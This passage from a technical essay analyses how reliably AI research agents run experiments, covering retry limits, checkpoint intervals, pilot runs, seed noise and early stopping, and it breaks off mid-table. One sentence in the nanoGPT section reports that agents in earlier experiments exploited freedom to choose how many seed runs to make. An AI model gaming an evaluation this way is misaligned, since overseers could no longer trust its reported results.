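If each training attempt has a p = 0.6 chance of success and the agent detects a share d = 0.8 of failures, the training stage's chance of success is at most 0.6/0.68, or 88%, however large the budget. If the agent also misses a fifth of its failures at the coding and analysis stages, the limits for those stages are 83% and 92%, and the limit for the whole project is 68%.

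Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this kind of ceiling for language models that keep generating programs until one passes its tests. If the tests sometimes pass wrong programs, more attempts cannot remove those errors. When wrong answers did harm, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

Stroebl and colleagues studied cheap attempts, where the budget allows so many that the ceiling matters. When runs are expensive, the agent may run out of money before it gets near the ceiling. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an exact formula for the chance of success with a limited number of attempts. In the training example, that chance is 79% after two runs and 85% after three, compared with 84% and 94% when the agent notices every failure. A fourth run would take another 300 GPU-hours and add only about two points,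 so a better check would help more at that stage.

Rejecting valid runs also lowers the ceiling. If the check in the example rejects a fifth of them, the ceiling falls from 88% to 86%, and the average number of runs until the agent accepts one rises from 1.5 to 1.8. That extra third of a run takes about 95 GPU-hours here, though it would be negligible if each attempt cost a few cents.

Checking a result several times is of limited help because the checks tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on a set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. A majority vote among such judges can even lower the ceiling on success with retries. This happens whenever the vote raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones, as it did on these problems but not on a set of science questions.

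*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) bounds the failure rate of a chain of steps when retries cannot remove every error. If one try at a step fails with probability ρ and the irremovable error per step is α, then a chain of N steps with R tries per step fails with probability at most N(ρ^R + α). For three steps with ρ = 0.4 and a target of at most 10% failures, the bound guarantees the target with four tries per step if α = 0 and five if α = 0.02. If α = 0.04, the irremovable errors alone add 12% to the bound, so it cannot guarantee the target with any number of tries.

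In all these formulas, a failure counts as noticed only if the agent acts on it. The agents that Fei and colleagues tested often found flaws but didn't correct them, which has the same effect on the final result as missing them.

Some failures also make retrying impossible. An agent might overwrite the only copy of its data, or tune its model on the test set and leave no unseen data to evaluate it on. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) models this with a probability π that an attempt ends the project. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the stage eventually succeeds with probability p/(p + π), after an average of 1/(p + π) attempts. With p = 0.6 and π = 0.05, retrying can raise the chance of success to at most 92%.

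*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses a similar model for errors within a single run. A run can be clean, contaminated by an error, or lost. At each step, a contaminated run recovers with probability r or is lost with probability b, which the paper sets at 0.05 for illustration. Given enough steps, the probability that it recovers before it is lost is r/(r + b), which is 50% when r is also 0.05 and 90% when r is 0.45. In this model, an agent's chance of surviving a long run depends mainly on how well it detects errors and recovers from them.

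### Faults that return on every attempt

The model's most optimistic assumption is that attempts are independent. A second run has a fresh chance of success if the first failed because of a random hardware fault, but if the data are mislabelled or the idea is wrong, it will fail too unless the agent finds the cause.

If a share u of projects contains a fault that no retry fixes, the agent can succeed in at most 1 − u of its projects, however many runs it makes. With u = 0.1 and the same 60% success rate on the first run, the training stage reaches 80% success after two runs and 87% after three. These faults can't be detected from the first-run success rate, which could be 60% whether all projects are equally risky or some are hopeless and the rest are easier than average.

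Retries help coding agents much less than they would if each attempt were independent. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) analysed records of an agent that made four separate attempts at each of 500 software repairs. The agent solved 59.7% with one attempt, close to the 60% in the training example. If its attempts had been independent, it would have solved about 97% after four, but it solved only 70.0%. The table compares this result with the training example under different assumptions.

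| Attempts | Independent, every failure noticed | 80% of failures noticed | 10% of projects unfixable | Software repairs in Huang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 59.7% |
| 2 | 84% | 79% | 80% | 66.1% |
| 3 | 94% | 85% | 87% | 68.5% |
| 4 | 97% | 87% | 89% | 70.0% |

Huang explains the pattern with an example. Suppose an agent solves half of its tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. It solves 50% overall on the first attempt. Nine in ten of the remaining tasks are from the harder half, so the second attempt solves only 18% of them and raises the total to 59%. If the agent had a 50% chance on every task, the second attempt would raise the total to 75%.

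The paper proves that retries raise the average cost per solved task whenever tasks differ in difficulty and each attempt at a task has the same cost and chance of success as the one before. In the software repairs, the average rose from $0.70 with one attempt to $1.32 with up to four. Each additional repair cost much more than the average, about $3.02 on the second attempt, $6.96 on the third and $10.14 on the fourth.

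If training runs of 300 GPU-hours each followed the same pattern, a success on the first run would take about 500 GPU-hours. Each additional success would take about 1,900 GPU-hours on the second run and 4,200 on the third. Nobody has shown that training runs follow this pattern. In these records, the agent started each attempt afresh, without information from the previous one, whereas a research agent can read the logs and change the recipe. If it finds the cause of the failure, its next attempt should have a better chance than the first.

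Yang proposes that a failed attempt left in an agent's working text misleads the agent and makes its next attempt less likely to succeed. The evidence is a coding agent that solved 76.1% of tasks on the first try and 81.2% within three tries. If the tries were independent, it would have solved 98.6% within three. Yang's model matches the 81.2% exactly, but only because Yang chose its one free parameter to produce that number. The gap could be explained just as well by some tasks being harder than others. Yang's paper also reports an agent that solved 49.5% of tasks in five fresh starts, compared with the 86.7% expected if the starts were independent, so a gap can appear even when no failed attempt is left in the working text.

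Other tests of AI systems show a similar pattern. Iyengar reports that a small language model solves an average of 27% of a set of mathematics problems per try. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them, but the measured solve rates imply 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), which gives agents tasks from scientific software, only 28% of model-task pairs had both successes and failures in three attempts. Gemini's outcome changed between attempts on 33 of 85 tasks, while Astra's changed on eight.

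Unequal difficulty also complicates estimates of how the chance of failure grows with task length. Ord's half-life model assumes a constant rate of failure for each minute a human would need, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton found that the rate fell with task length for every model tested. If this is right, agents do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, and worse on short ones.

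But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that such data cannot show whether the failure rate falls within a task. Even if every task had its own constant failure rate, the hard tasks would drop out first and the average rate would appear to decline. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. In data from the evaluation organisation METR, 83% of sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

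In four experiments with two language models, Zhao also found that asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps shared by the short and long versions of a task. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the effect. Success rates measured on separate stages may therefore be too high for the same stages in a long project, so multiplying them would overestimate the project's odds of success even before any retries.

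### Interruptions and checkpoints

Long runs also stop for reasons unrelated to the experiment, such as a hardware fault or a cloud provider taking back a machine. Engineers who run large computers have studied these interruptions for decades, and the mathematics they use is more mature than the work on agents.

Assume that interruptions arrive at a constant average rate λ and that the run needs T hours without one. The chance of getting through is e^(−λT), so a run that restarts from the beginning each time suffers an average of e^(λT) − 1 interruptions before it finishes. *A Utilization Model for Optimization of Checkpoint Intervals in Distributed Stream Processing* (2019) gives the average time lost in each one as 1/λ − T/(e^(λT) − 1). Multiplying the two and adding the T hours of the successful run gives the expected total:

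T + (e^(λT) − 1)/λ − T = (e^(λT) − 1)/λ.

If the run is as long as the average time between interruptions, then λT = 1 and the expected time is 1.72T, because the run is interrupted 1.72 times on average and loses about 0.42T each time. The expected time grows quickly with the run's length. A run three times as long as the average time between interruptions takes, on average, about 6.4 times its nominal length.

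With checkpoints, an interruption destroys only the work done since the last save, so one long run behaves like several short ones. If the run is split into ten equal segments, and ignoring the time needed to save and restart, the expected total is ten times the expected time for a run of length T/10, or 1.05T when λT = 1. A training run of 300 GPU-hours would then use about 316 on average, compared with 515 without checkpoints. With 1,000 GPU-hours, the agent could expect to complete about three runs with checkpoints and fewer than two without them.

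Saving a checkpoint takes time, so a run can save too often as well as too rarely. Let C be the time to save a checkpoint, W the working time between saves and M the average time between interruptions. Saving wastes a fraction C/W of the time. An interruption falls halfway between two saves on average, so repeating the lost work wastes about another W/(2M). The total waste is smallest when W = √(2CM), a rule Young published in 1974.

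Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, refined Young's rule for systems with frequent interruptions. With a five-minute save and one interruption a day, Young's rule gives a checkpoint every 120 minutes and Daly's every 117, so Young's simpler rule is accurate enough for most training runs. At that spacing, saving checkpoints and redoing lost work together take about 8% of the time. The rule assumes a constant failure rate. According to Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, in *A survey on checkpointing strategies*, real processors often fail more frequently early in a run than later, but the rule still seems to work well in many cases.

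None of this helps when the recipe is wrong, as with the leaking data split. The formula for interruptions assumes that the saved state is sound and that the same program will succeed if it runs uninterrupted, and neither is true when the recipe is bad.

Engineers face a similar problem with silent errors, which corrupt a calculation without stopping it. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues explain that if such an error occurs before a checkpoint is saved and is detected afterwards, the checkpoint contains the error too. An older checkpoint may be sound, but it is hard to know which one. Their solution is to verify the calculation just before each save. The error is detected only at that point, so the whole interval of work is lost, which is twice the average loss from a crash. If verification takes time V, the best interval between saves becomes √(M(V + C)).

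Adding two extra quick checks between saves cuts the average amount of repeated work by a third. An agent can similarly lower the detection delay f by checking the data and code at several points during a run. If a fault entered late, for example when the agent changed the training data halfway through, restarting from an earlier checkpoint can still preserve part of the run.

### Evidence from research agents

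Several parts of this model are well established, including the arithmetic of independent retries, the ceiling set by imperfect checks and the checkpoint formulas. But no published study appears to have fitted the whole model to research agents by measuring stage success rates, detection delays, missed failures and shared faults together. The evidence on repeated attempts comes almost entirely from coding, mathematics and other tasks where retrying takes few resources.

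*ResearchGym* comes closest to measuring reliability at several levels. Its agent improved on the given baseline in the main part of the task in one of 15 complete runs and completed an average of 26.5% of the subtasks. Between 83% and 87% of its individual actions, such as running a command or editing a file, caused no error. These per-action rates cannot serve as stage probabilities. At 85% per action, the chance of ten actions in a row without an error is only 20%, but a failed command is usually easy to repeat, and an action without an error can still produce a wrong result.

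Evidence from production systems is partial. When LinkedIn's early checks let a model through to full training, they were right about 84% of the time, and this rate sets the ceiling in the formula for missed failures. The final evaluation caught the models that the checks wrongly let through, so those models used compute but did not become false results. The reported figures don't include how many good models the checks rejected.

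Fitting the model would be expensive because researchers would need to run the same research project many times from the same starting point, record the cost of each attempt, and check independently which results were valid. Ten repetitions of the three-stage example with three training runs each would use up to 9,000 GPU-hours, most of the budget that Hugging Face gave its agent for an entire campaign, and would still give only a rough estimate of a single success rate.

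## How far can a small pilot run be trusted?

A pilot run is a smaller or shorter run that an agent uses to decide whether a full run is worth the compute and time. An agent with enough compute for only two or three full runs can often do dozens of pilots, but they help only if their results also hold in full runs.

Some pilots only check whether the code runs, like LinkedIn's 30-step training check. These are fairly trustworthy, because a missing file or mismatched matrix shapes will stop a short run just as they would a long one. But a small model may fit in memory when the full one does not, so a memory check needs the full-size model, though only for a few steps. A short check would also have missed the damaged image that stalled a Hugging Face run after four hours.

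Researchers use other pilots to test whether an effect, such as the gain from a new data mixture, will hold at full size. This is harder, because a pilot can run without errors and still favour the wrong recipe. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues that small runs alone cannot establish whether their results extend to larger ones, so researchers have to check with additional experiments at a larger scale.

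### When a pilot saves compute

Suppose an agent pilots every candidate recipe and gives a full run only to those that pass. A share p of the candidates would succeed at full size. The pilot uses a fraction r of the compute of a full run and rejects a share s of the bad candidates and a share a of the good ones.

Each candidate uses r for its pilot. It then uses a full run if it is good and passes, with probability p(1 − a), or if it is bad and slips through, with probability (1 − p)(1 − s). Only the good candidates that pass produce a success, so the expected cost per success, measured in full runs, is

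[r + p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − s)] / [p(1 − a)].

Without pilots, the cost is 1/p. The table compares the two for a pilot that costs 5% of a full run.

| Share of good candidates (p) | No pilot | Good pilot (s = 0.8, a = 0.1) | Poor pilot (s = 0.5, a = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 1.16 |

When most candidates fail, a good pilot more than halves the cost of a success. When nine in ten succeed, it saves almost nothing, and a poor pilot wastes compute. Comparing the formula with 1/p shows that a pilot saves compute only if

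r < (1 − p)(s − a).

The good pilot breaks even at 56% of a full run when 20% of candidates are good (p = 0.2), but at only 7% when p = 0.9. A pilot that rejects good and bad candidates at the same rate (s = a) saves nothing, however short it is. A two-minute check that the code works before a 38-hour run has a relative size r of about 0.001. If the check never rejects working code and catches 30% of bad candidates, it is worthwhile even at p = 0.9, where the limit on r is 0.03.

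Pilots also improve the odds under a fixed budget. Suppose an agent has 1,000 GPU-hours, a full run takes 300 and p is 0.2. Three full runs without pilots give it a 49% chance of at least one success. If it instead reserves 600 GPU-hours for two full runs, the remaining 400 are enough for 26 pilots of 15 GPU-hours each. A candidate that passes the good pilot has a 53% chance of success, so full runs of two such candidates give a 78% chance of at least one success.

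These calculations assume that the agent has plenty of candidates and can easily replace a good one that the pilot rejects. They also assume that it knows s and a, which depend on how well small runs predict large ones.

### Why the best recipe can change with scale

A model's loss usually falls smoothly as training compute grows. Researchers describe the trend with a fitted curve called a scaling law. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, use the form

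L(C) = E + A/C^α,

where C is the compute, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and A and α determine how quickly the rest shrinks.

The loss curves of two training recipes can cross as compute grows, so the recipe that does better in a small pilot may do worse at full scale. Suppose, as an invented example, that recipe X has a loss of 2.0 + 2.0/C^0.25 and recipe Y a loss of 1.9 + 2.2/C^0.25, where C is compute as a multiple of the pilot's. In the pilot, X has the lower loss, 4.0 against 4.1. The curves cross at 16 times the pilot's compute, and at 100 times, Y has the lower loss, 2.60 against 2.63. A single pilot of this size would always favour X, whereas pilots at several sizes could reveal the crossing. Each recipe would need at least three sizes, because a curve of this form has three unknowns.

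The best training settings can also change with model size. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves a model's weights. In an example from *AutoLLMResearch* (Guo, Chawla and colleagues, 2026), the best rate was 0.00195 for a model with 268 million weights and 0.00069 for one with 429 million. An agent that tuned the rate on the smaller model and reused it would train the larger one at almost three times its best rate.

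In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, three training techniques hurt accuracy on an easier problem but helped on a harder one. The agent first worked with a network of 5.8 million parameters and photographs in ten classes. Accuracy rose when it stopped blending pairs of training images, softening the correct labels and randomly skipping parts of the network. With 22 million parameters and 100 classes, all three techniques helped. The effects ranged from 0.13 to 0.77 percentage points, so noise could explain the smallest. Because the network and the dataset changed together, we can't tell which one caused the reversals.

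The agent carried its old settings into the new phase and rechecked them only after a human told it to. The paper suggests recording the conditions under which each finding held and retesting the most important findings whenever those conditions change.

Short runs can mislead even when the model and data stay the same. Chen and colleagues took six programs that agents had optimised, using ten-minute runs, to reach a set quality with less time, less data or fewer updates. They then trained these programs for an hour alongside the original. One reached a loss of 0.959 bits per byte in 30 minutes, while the original needed about 48 minutes and far more data.

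By the end of the hour, the original had overtaken all six, finishing at 0.930 against 0.937 to 0.977 for the others. Chen and colleagues attribute this largely to learning-rate schedules designed for short runs. In one program, the rate had fallen to zero after about 24 minutes, so the model stopped learning.

The ideas from the short searches transferred to longer runs better than the programs did. When the researchers gave an agent a library of these ideas and let it adapt them using one-hour runs, it reached 0.911 with a model of the original size. A short pilot may therefore identify a useful idea even if its exact settings are wrong for a longer run.

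### How well small models rank recipes

Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 collections of text at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They then checked how often they could use small models to predict which of two collections would be better at the largest size. Predictions from models with 150 million parameters were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and took about 2% of the compute of a full-size run.

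The researchers also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several small sizes, but none made better decisions for the same compute than ranking the collections at one size. Fitting a curve requires extra runs, and errors in the fit grow as the curve extends further from the data. An agent choosing between recipes may therefore do better with one larger pilot than with several tiny ones, although a more accurate fitting method could change this.

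How far a pilot can be trusted also depends on what it measures. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that small models often score near chance on benchmarks, and that their loss on general text is a poor guide to later benchmark scores. Even if loss follows a smooth curve, it may not predict the result a researcher cares about.

Magnusson and colleagues partly solved the problem by measuring the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. This probability can rise before the model starts choosing that answer, so it can show improvement that a count of correct answers would not. With this kind of measure, the researchers could predict the better collection more than 80% of the time on several benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge and coding, using 0.01% of the full-size compute. Other benchmarks remained hard to predict at every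 small size.

In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that a pilot can also mislead if every small model is trained with the same settings. Researchers usually keep the settings fixed to make the comparison fair, but different data need different settings. In one test, slightly raising the learning rate reversed the ranking of two versions of a dataset that differed in how strictly duplicates had been removed. The team that trains the full model will tune its settings to the chosen data, so the pilot should predict which data will be best after tuning.

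Their solution is to train the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. If a training step with learning rate η moves the weights against the gradient g of the training loss, the change in validation loss is approximately

−η (g_val · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg,

where g_val is the gradient of the validation loss and H describes its curvature. The first term measures how well the training data point the model towards the validation data. The second depends on curvature and can reverse the ranking at ordinary learning rates. It shrinks with the square of η, so at a tiny rate the first term dominates. The resulting models are poor, but their order is informative.

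Wang and colleagues ranked 23 data recipes using small models, then compared that ranking with one from larger models tuned separately for each recipe. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was below 0.75 when the small models were trained at standard learning rates and above 0.92 at low ones. The finding took more than 20,000 training runs to establish and covers models of up to 1 billion parameters that see their data only once. An agent can use low learning rates in its own pilot runs without repeating that work, but it cannot assume that they will work as well for testing changes to the network or for predicting the results of much larger models.

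Researchers also use rules that adjust settings with model size, so they don't have to tune each size separately. One method, μTransfer, rescales a network's starting weights and learning rates so that the best base learning rate stays roughly constant as the network gets wider. Such rules remove one cause of changing rankings, but one recipe may still overtake another as models grow.

There is less evidence at larger sizes. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) took seven recipes from a search on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and tested them on one with 7 billion. The two best recipes swapped places but were almost tied. A recipe six points behind the winner on the small model finished only 0.14 points behind it on the larger one. An agent that kept only the top two would have lost little here, but the size of a lead in the pilot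 was a poor predictor of its size on the larger model.

### Training an agent to extrapolate

Guo and colleagues trained an agent to use low-compute experiments to choose settings for high-compute ones. They built a library of results representing more than a million GPU-hours, mostly from public datasets. It covers model design, learning rates and batch sizes, reinforcement-learning settings and mixtures of training data. When the agent proposes a setting, the library returns the recorded result in less than a second, so the agent can practise without training a model each time.

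The agent receives the best settings from smaller experiments, along with details such as model size and amount of data, and proposes settings for a larger one. The researchers first trained it on examples of successful searches, then used reinforcement learning to reward good choices throughout a search. In tests, it had one to five attempts at experiments larger than any in its training.

The agent's score was its regret, the gap between its best setting and the best possible one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training reduced average regret from 0.247 to 0.035. In one case, the untrained agent chose the highest available learning rate, 0.0055, for a model with 536 million parameters, because it reasoned that more data called for a higher rate and ignored the effect of model size. The trained agent considered both data and model size and chose 0.00195.

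The researchers also gave the agent only misleading pilots, small experiments whose best setting was the worst one at full size. The agent's performance suffered, though less than that of an earlier method, whose regret rose to about 0.43. The agent recovered once the researchers mixed in less misleading examples. An agent that sees only misleading pilots has little basis for correcting them, so a few runs at intermediate sizes could be worth the compute.

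Guo and colleagues estimate that their method would use 3.6 times fewer GPU-hours than starting each search afresh, but only after 30 tasks, and they extrapolated that figure from fewer tasks. The agent also chose from settings whose results were already recorded, so it never had to write the training code or work out whether a bad result came from a bug.

### How ArchPilot decides when to use pilots

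*ArchPilot* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses pilot runs throughout its search and checks them against full runs. One agent writes and repairs training scripts, another evaluates them, and a third decides which script to develop next.

The pilot trains each candidate for one pass over 10% of the data. The evaluating agent starts with three measures: the ordinary validation loss, the loss after adding noise to the inputs, and the loss after hiding some input features. It combines them into a weighted average, called the proxy score.

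ArchPilot arranges the scripts in a tree, where each branch is a modification of an earlier script. It chooses the branch with the highest value of

Q/N + c√(ln N_parent / N),

where Q is the total reward from that branch, N is the number of visits to it, N_parent is the number of visits to the script it came from, and c sets how much to favour exploration. The first part favours branches that have done well and the second favours those that the system has rarely tried. A script earns reward for running, for fixing a bug and for improving the score, which is usually the proxy score.

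Once at least five candidates have had full runs, the evaluating agent adjusts the proxy score's weights so that the score better matches the full results. If the weights change enough, ArchPilot rescores every candidate and restarts the search from the best ones. It gives zero weight to any measure that has ever failed to produce a valid score, and it does not attribute that failure to the candidate's script.

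ArchPilot switches its pilots off and relies on full runs in three situations:

- the compute budget is critically low
- less than two hours of wall-clock time remain
- too many scripts contain bugs, which suggests that the pilot task is a poor match for the real one

The first two rules make sense because a pilot is useful only if the agent can still act on its result. Near the deadline, a complete run that produces a valid answer is more useful than a promising score on 10% of the data.

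Yuan and colleagues tested ArchPilot on the 75 competitions of MLE-bench, with 2.5 GPU-hours for each. It beat the median human entry in 29.3% of them, compared with 26.7% and 24.0% for two systems that rely on full runs, a difference of two and four competitions. Its advantage in average ranking was larger on the hardest tasks than across the whole benchmark, as would be expected if pilots help most when full runs take a lot of compute. But the systems differ in other ways too, so the pilots may not explain the whole gain.

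### Lucky and unlucky seeds

Even if a pilot perfectly matches the full task, its results vary with the random seed. This variation can make a useless change look like an improvement or hide a real one.

Choosing the best of many results makes the first error more likely. If an agent runs eight equally good recipes once each, the best result will on average be about 1.4 standard deviations better than their true performance. On the Apple version of autoresearch, where the noise had a standard deviation of 0.038 bits per byte, the winner would appear to gain about 0.054 from noise alone. With 100 equally good recipes, the average exaggeration is 2.5 standard deviations.

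Rerunning the winner with new seeds removes this bias only if the agent leaves out the original result. If it averages the original run with two new ones, about a third of the bias remains.

The second error is easier to overlook because an agent rarely returns to an idea that failed. Suppose a recipe is better than the baseline by one standard deviation of the noise. The table gives the chance that it will still look worse.

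| Seeds per recipe | Total runs | Chance that a real gain looks like a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24% |
| 3 | 6 | 11% |
| 8 | 16 | 2% |

Running more seeds per idea leaves less compute for other ideas. The Hugging Face budget covered 36 full runs, enough to test 36 recipes once or 12 recipes three times. In the study of network designs, the agent tried 18 ideas on ImageNet in runs a third of the full length, and its best result was a gain of 0.26 percentage points. The team decided the gain was too small to justify another week on H100s to confirm it at full length. That was a reasonable decision, but it leaves open whether the gain was real.

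An agent can reduce the noise in a comparison without more runs by testing both recipes with the same seed. If each recipe's result has standard deviation σ and the two results have correlation ρ, the difference between them has standard deviation σ√(2(1 − ρ)). With independent seeds, ρ is zero and the standard deviation is 1.41σ. If sharing a seed raises ρ to 0.9, it falls to 0.45σ. Matching that with independent seeds would take ten seeds per recipe. Sharing seeds works best for small changes, since very different recipes may respond differently to the same seed.

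### How agents handled noise in 153 nanoGPT runs

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, compared how 18 AI models deal with these problems. The company launched 153 agent runs on the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. Each agent had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access, and some worked for more than a week. The agents started from a recipe that took 3,290 steps, when the human record was 2,600.

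To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe with eight fixed seeds and achieve an average loss below 3.27859. The target was 3.28, and the threshold was set slightly lower so that a recipe with a true average loss of exactly 3.28 would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck. If the noise is roughly normal, this implies a standard deviation of about 0.0013 between seeds. The company fixed the number of runs because agents in earlier experiments had exploited the freedom to choose it.

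The stronger models usually screened an idea with one seed, used three if the result was borderline, and ran all eight only when they expected the recipe to pass. Weaker models abandoned whole groups of ideas after one seed and discarded gains that were too small to set a record alone. They also treated their own crashes as evidence against an idea. Grok 4.5 twice dropped row normalization, a useful technique, because of bugs in its own scaling code.

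The better agents also retested ideas after the recipe changed. Claude Opus 5 returned to a setting it had already tuned and got a new record. Kimi K3 removed two techniques that had contributed to an earlier record, because a later change had made them useless. Claude Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that made things worse separately but helped together. One of its late retests saved 31 steps.

Prime Intellect gave the agents a noise estimate in their instructions that was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the results. In 42, the agent also found that rerunning a recipe with the same seed gave slightly different results, because GPU calculations are not perfectly repeatable. This variation was much smaller than seed noise, and several agents began comparing recipes on shared seeds. Measuring the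 noise probably helped, but stronger models may simply have been more likely to do it.

Fable 5 had the best result at 2,726 steps, followed by Opus 5 at 2,920. Almost all the models found similar ideas, so Prime Intellect attributes much of the difference to how they ran and interpreted experiments.

The comparison between models has its own selection problem. Prime Intellect usually launched at least three runs per model and continued the most promising after about 24 hours. At that point, two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps, while the leading runs of Fable 5 and Opus 5 were only 35 steps apart. The final records are real, since each passed the eight-seed test, but a model's best run overstates its typical performance. The final gap of 194 steps between the top two is harder to attribute to luck.

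Some agents used simulations much smaller than a training run. When the SOAP optimizer produced a loss of 4.79, compared with about 3.31 for the existing optimizer, Kimi K3 tested it on a simple problem with a known solution. The same failure appeared, and the agent traced it to a running average that the code had not updated correctly. Fixing this lowered the loss to 3.57, which was still worse than the existing optimizer's, so the agent rejected SOAP because of its performance rather than a bug.

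Simulations were less reliable for predicting improvements. In another test, Kimi K3 found coefficients that made one step of the optimizer almost mathematically perfect, but in actual training they gave a loss 0.002 higher than the standard coefficients did.

### Two unpublished papers

The speedrun has a clear score and a known amount of noise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions where the agents had to decide what would count as good evidence. They gave the central question from each of two unpublished conference papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data.

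Each agent had six days, including a 24-hour extension, and $3,000 for language model use, plus separate GPU credits. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the two resulting papers and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The reviewers found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents dropped those ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. Such tests are underpowered, so they often miss real effects. The agents began with their most ambitious ideas, so each hasty rejection left them with something less interesting.

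The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It abandoned its main hypothesis when an early test found no effect, then used larger models to confirm the negative result. The agent working on tabular data rejected six approaches to building a detector in its first 14 hours, then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. One reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

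Both agents had enough money left for a better test, as they had spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000 (Buntz, 2026, *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*). AI reviewers repeatedly criticised their drafts, but the agents mostly responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims.

A simple calculation helps explain why this approach was so damaging. Suppose an agent has six ideas, each with a 20% chance of being good. If its pilots wrongly reject 10% of good ideas, the chance that at least one good idea survives is 70%. If they reject 60%, it falls to 39%. The agent could make up for these losses by trying more ideas if it had an endless supply, but with only six and most of its budget unspent, it would do better to repeat the pilots with more data before giving up on any idea.

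Kirgis and colleagues gave the tabular question to a second system, GPT-5.6 Sol, which made a similar mistake but spent its budget differently. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days. It spent most of the money moving between hypotheses and began testing one at a larger scale only when little remained. Unlike the first agent, which relied mostly on artificial changes, it found a real dataset with the kind of change it was meant to detect.

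The study covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. The task also required a paper, which may have encouraged the agents to write up negative results instead of starting again. But the reviewers mainly objected to the choice of data and experiments, and the agents could have improved both within their budgets.

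## When should a training run be stopped early?

A recipe that did well in its pilot may look poor a third of the way through the full run, and the agent must then decide whether to let it finish. Early stopping here means stopping a run before its planned end, to save compute and time, because the results so far settle the decision. Machine learning researchers also use the term for halting training once the validation loss starts to rise, so that the model does not memorise its data.

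The agent has already spent the compute for the first part of the run, so only the remaining part should affect the decision. Suppose a fresh run costs c and succeeds with probability p. The current run has completed a fraction f and, judging by its results so far, will succeed with probability q. If the agent stops, it will pay c/p on average for a success. If it continues, it pays (1 − f)c, and with probability 1 − q it still has to pay c/p afterwards. Continuing is cheaper on average when

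q > p(1 − f).

With p = 0.6, a run that is one-tenth complete should continue only if q is above 0.54. The threshold falls to 0.3 at the halfway point and 0.06 at nine-tenths. An agent should therefore be more willing to stop a run that starts badly than one that is nearly done. The formula assumes that the agent can start as many fresh runs as it needs. If it has no budget for another, it should usually finish the current one.

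### Thresholds, planned tests and extrapolation

Estimating q from a partial run is hard, and many agents instead use a fixed threshold, such as stopping any run that is more than 20% slower than the baseline. Thresholds work well for quantities that settle early. The time per training step is usually steady within minutes, so an agent can tell early that a run will take too long. The loss keeps falling and varies with the seed, so a threshold on it needs a margin. If the losses of good runs follow a normal distribution and the threshold is two standard deviations above their average, the rule wrongly stops about 2% of them.

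An agent that compares recipes over several seeds can stop once a statistical test finds a clear difference, but it has to plan when to test. Suppose two recipes are equally good and the agent accepts a 5% risk of wrongly declaring a winner. If it tests five times as results come in and stops at the first positive result, the risk rises to about 14%. The usual remedy, also used in medical trials, is to fix the number of tests in advance and require stronger evidence at each one. With three evenly spaced tests, a significance threshold of about 2.2% for each keeps the total risk at 5%.

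The agent can also extrapolate the learning curve, the record of loss against training steps. It fits a formula to the results so far, predicts the final loss, and stops the run if it is unlikely to beat the best one already finished. The prediction depends heavily on the formula. Suppose a run will last 16,000 steps, and its loss is 4.00 after 1,000 steps and 3.50 after 4,000. If the loss follows E + A/t^0.5, where t is the number of steps and E and A are fitted constants, it will end at 3.25. If it follows E + A/t^0.25, it will end at 3.15. Both formulas fit the two measurements, so if the best earlier run ended at 3.20, the agent cannot yet tell whether to stop. It needs either more measurements or a rule that stops a run only when even the lowest predicted loss is higher than the best run's.

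### Successive halving

An agent with many candidates can rank them instead of using a threshold. In successive halving, it trains every candidate briefly, drops the worse half, doubles the training length and repeats until one is left. The table shows how much training this takes for sixteen candidates, counting one full run as one unit.

| Round | Candidates | Length reached | Cost if each round restarts | Cost if runs resume from checkpoints |
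|---|---|---|---|---|
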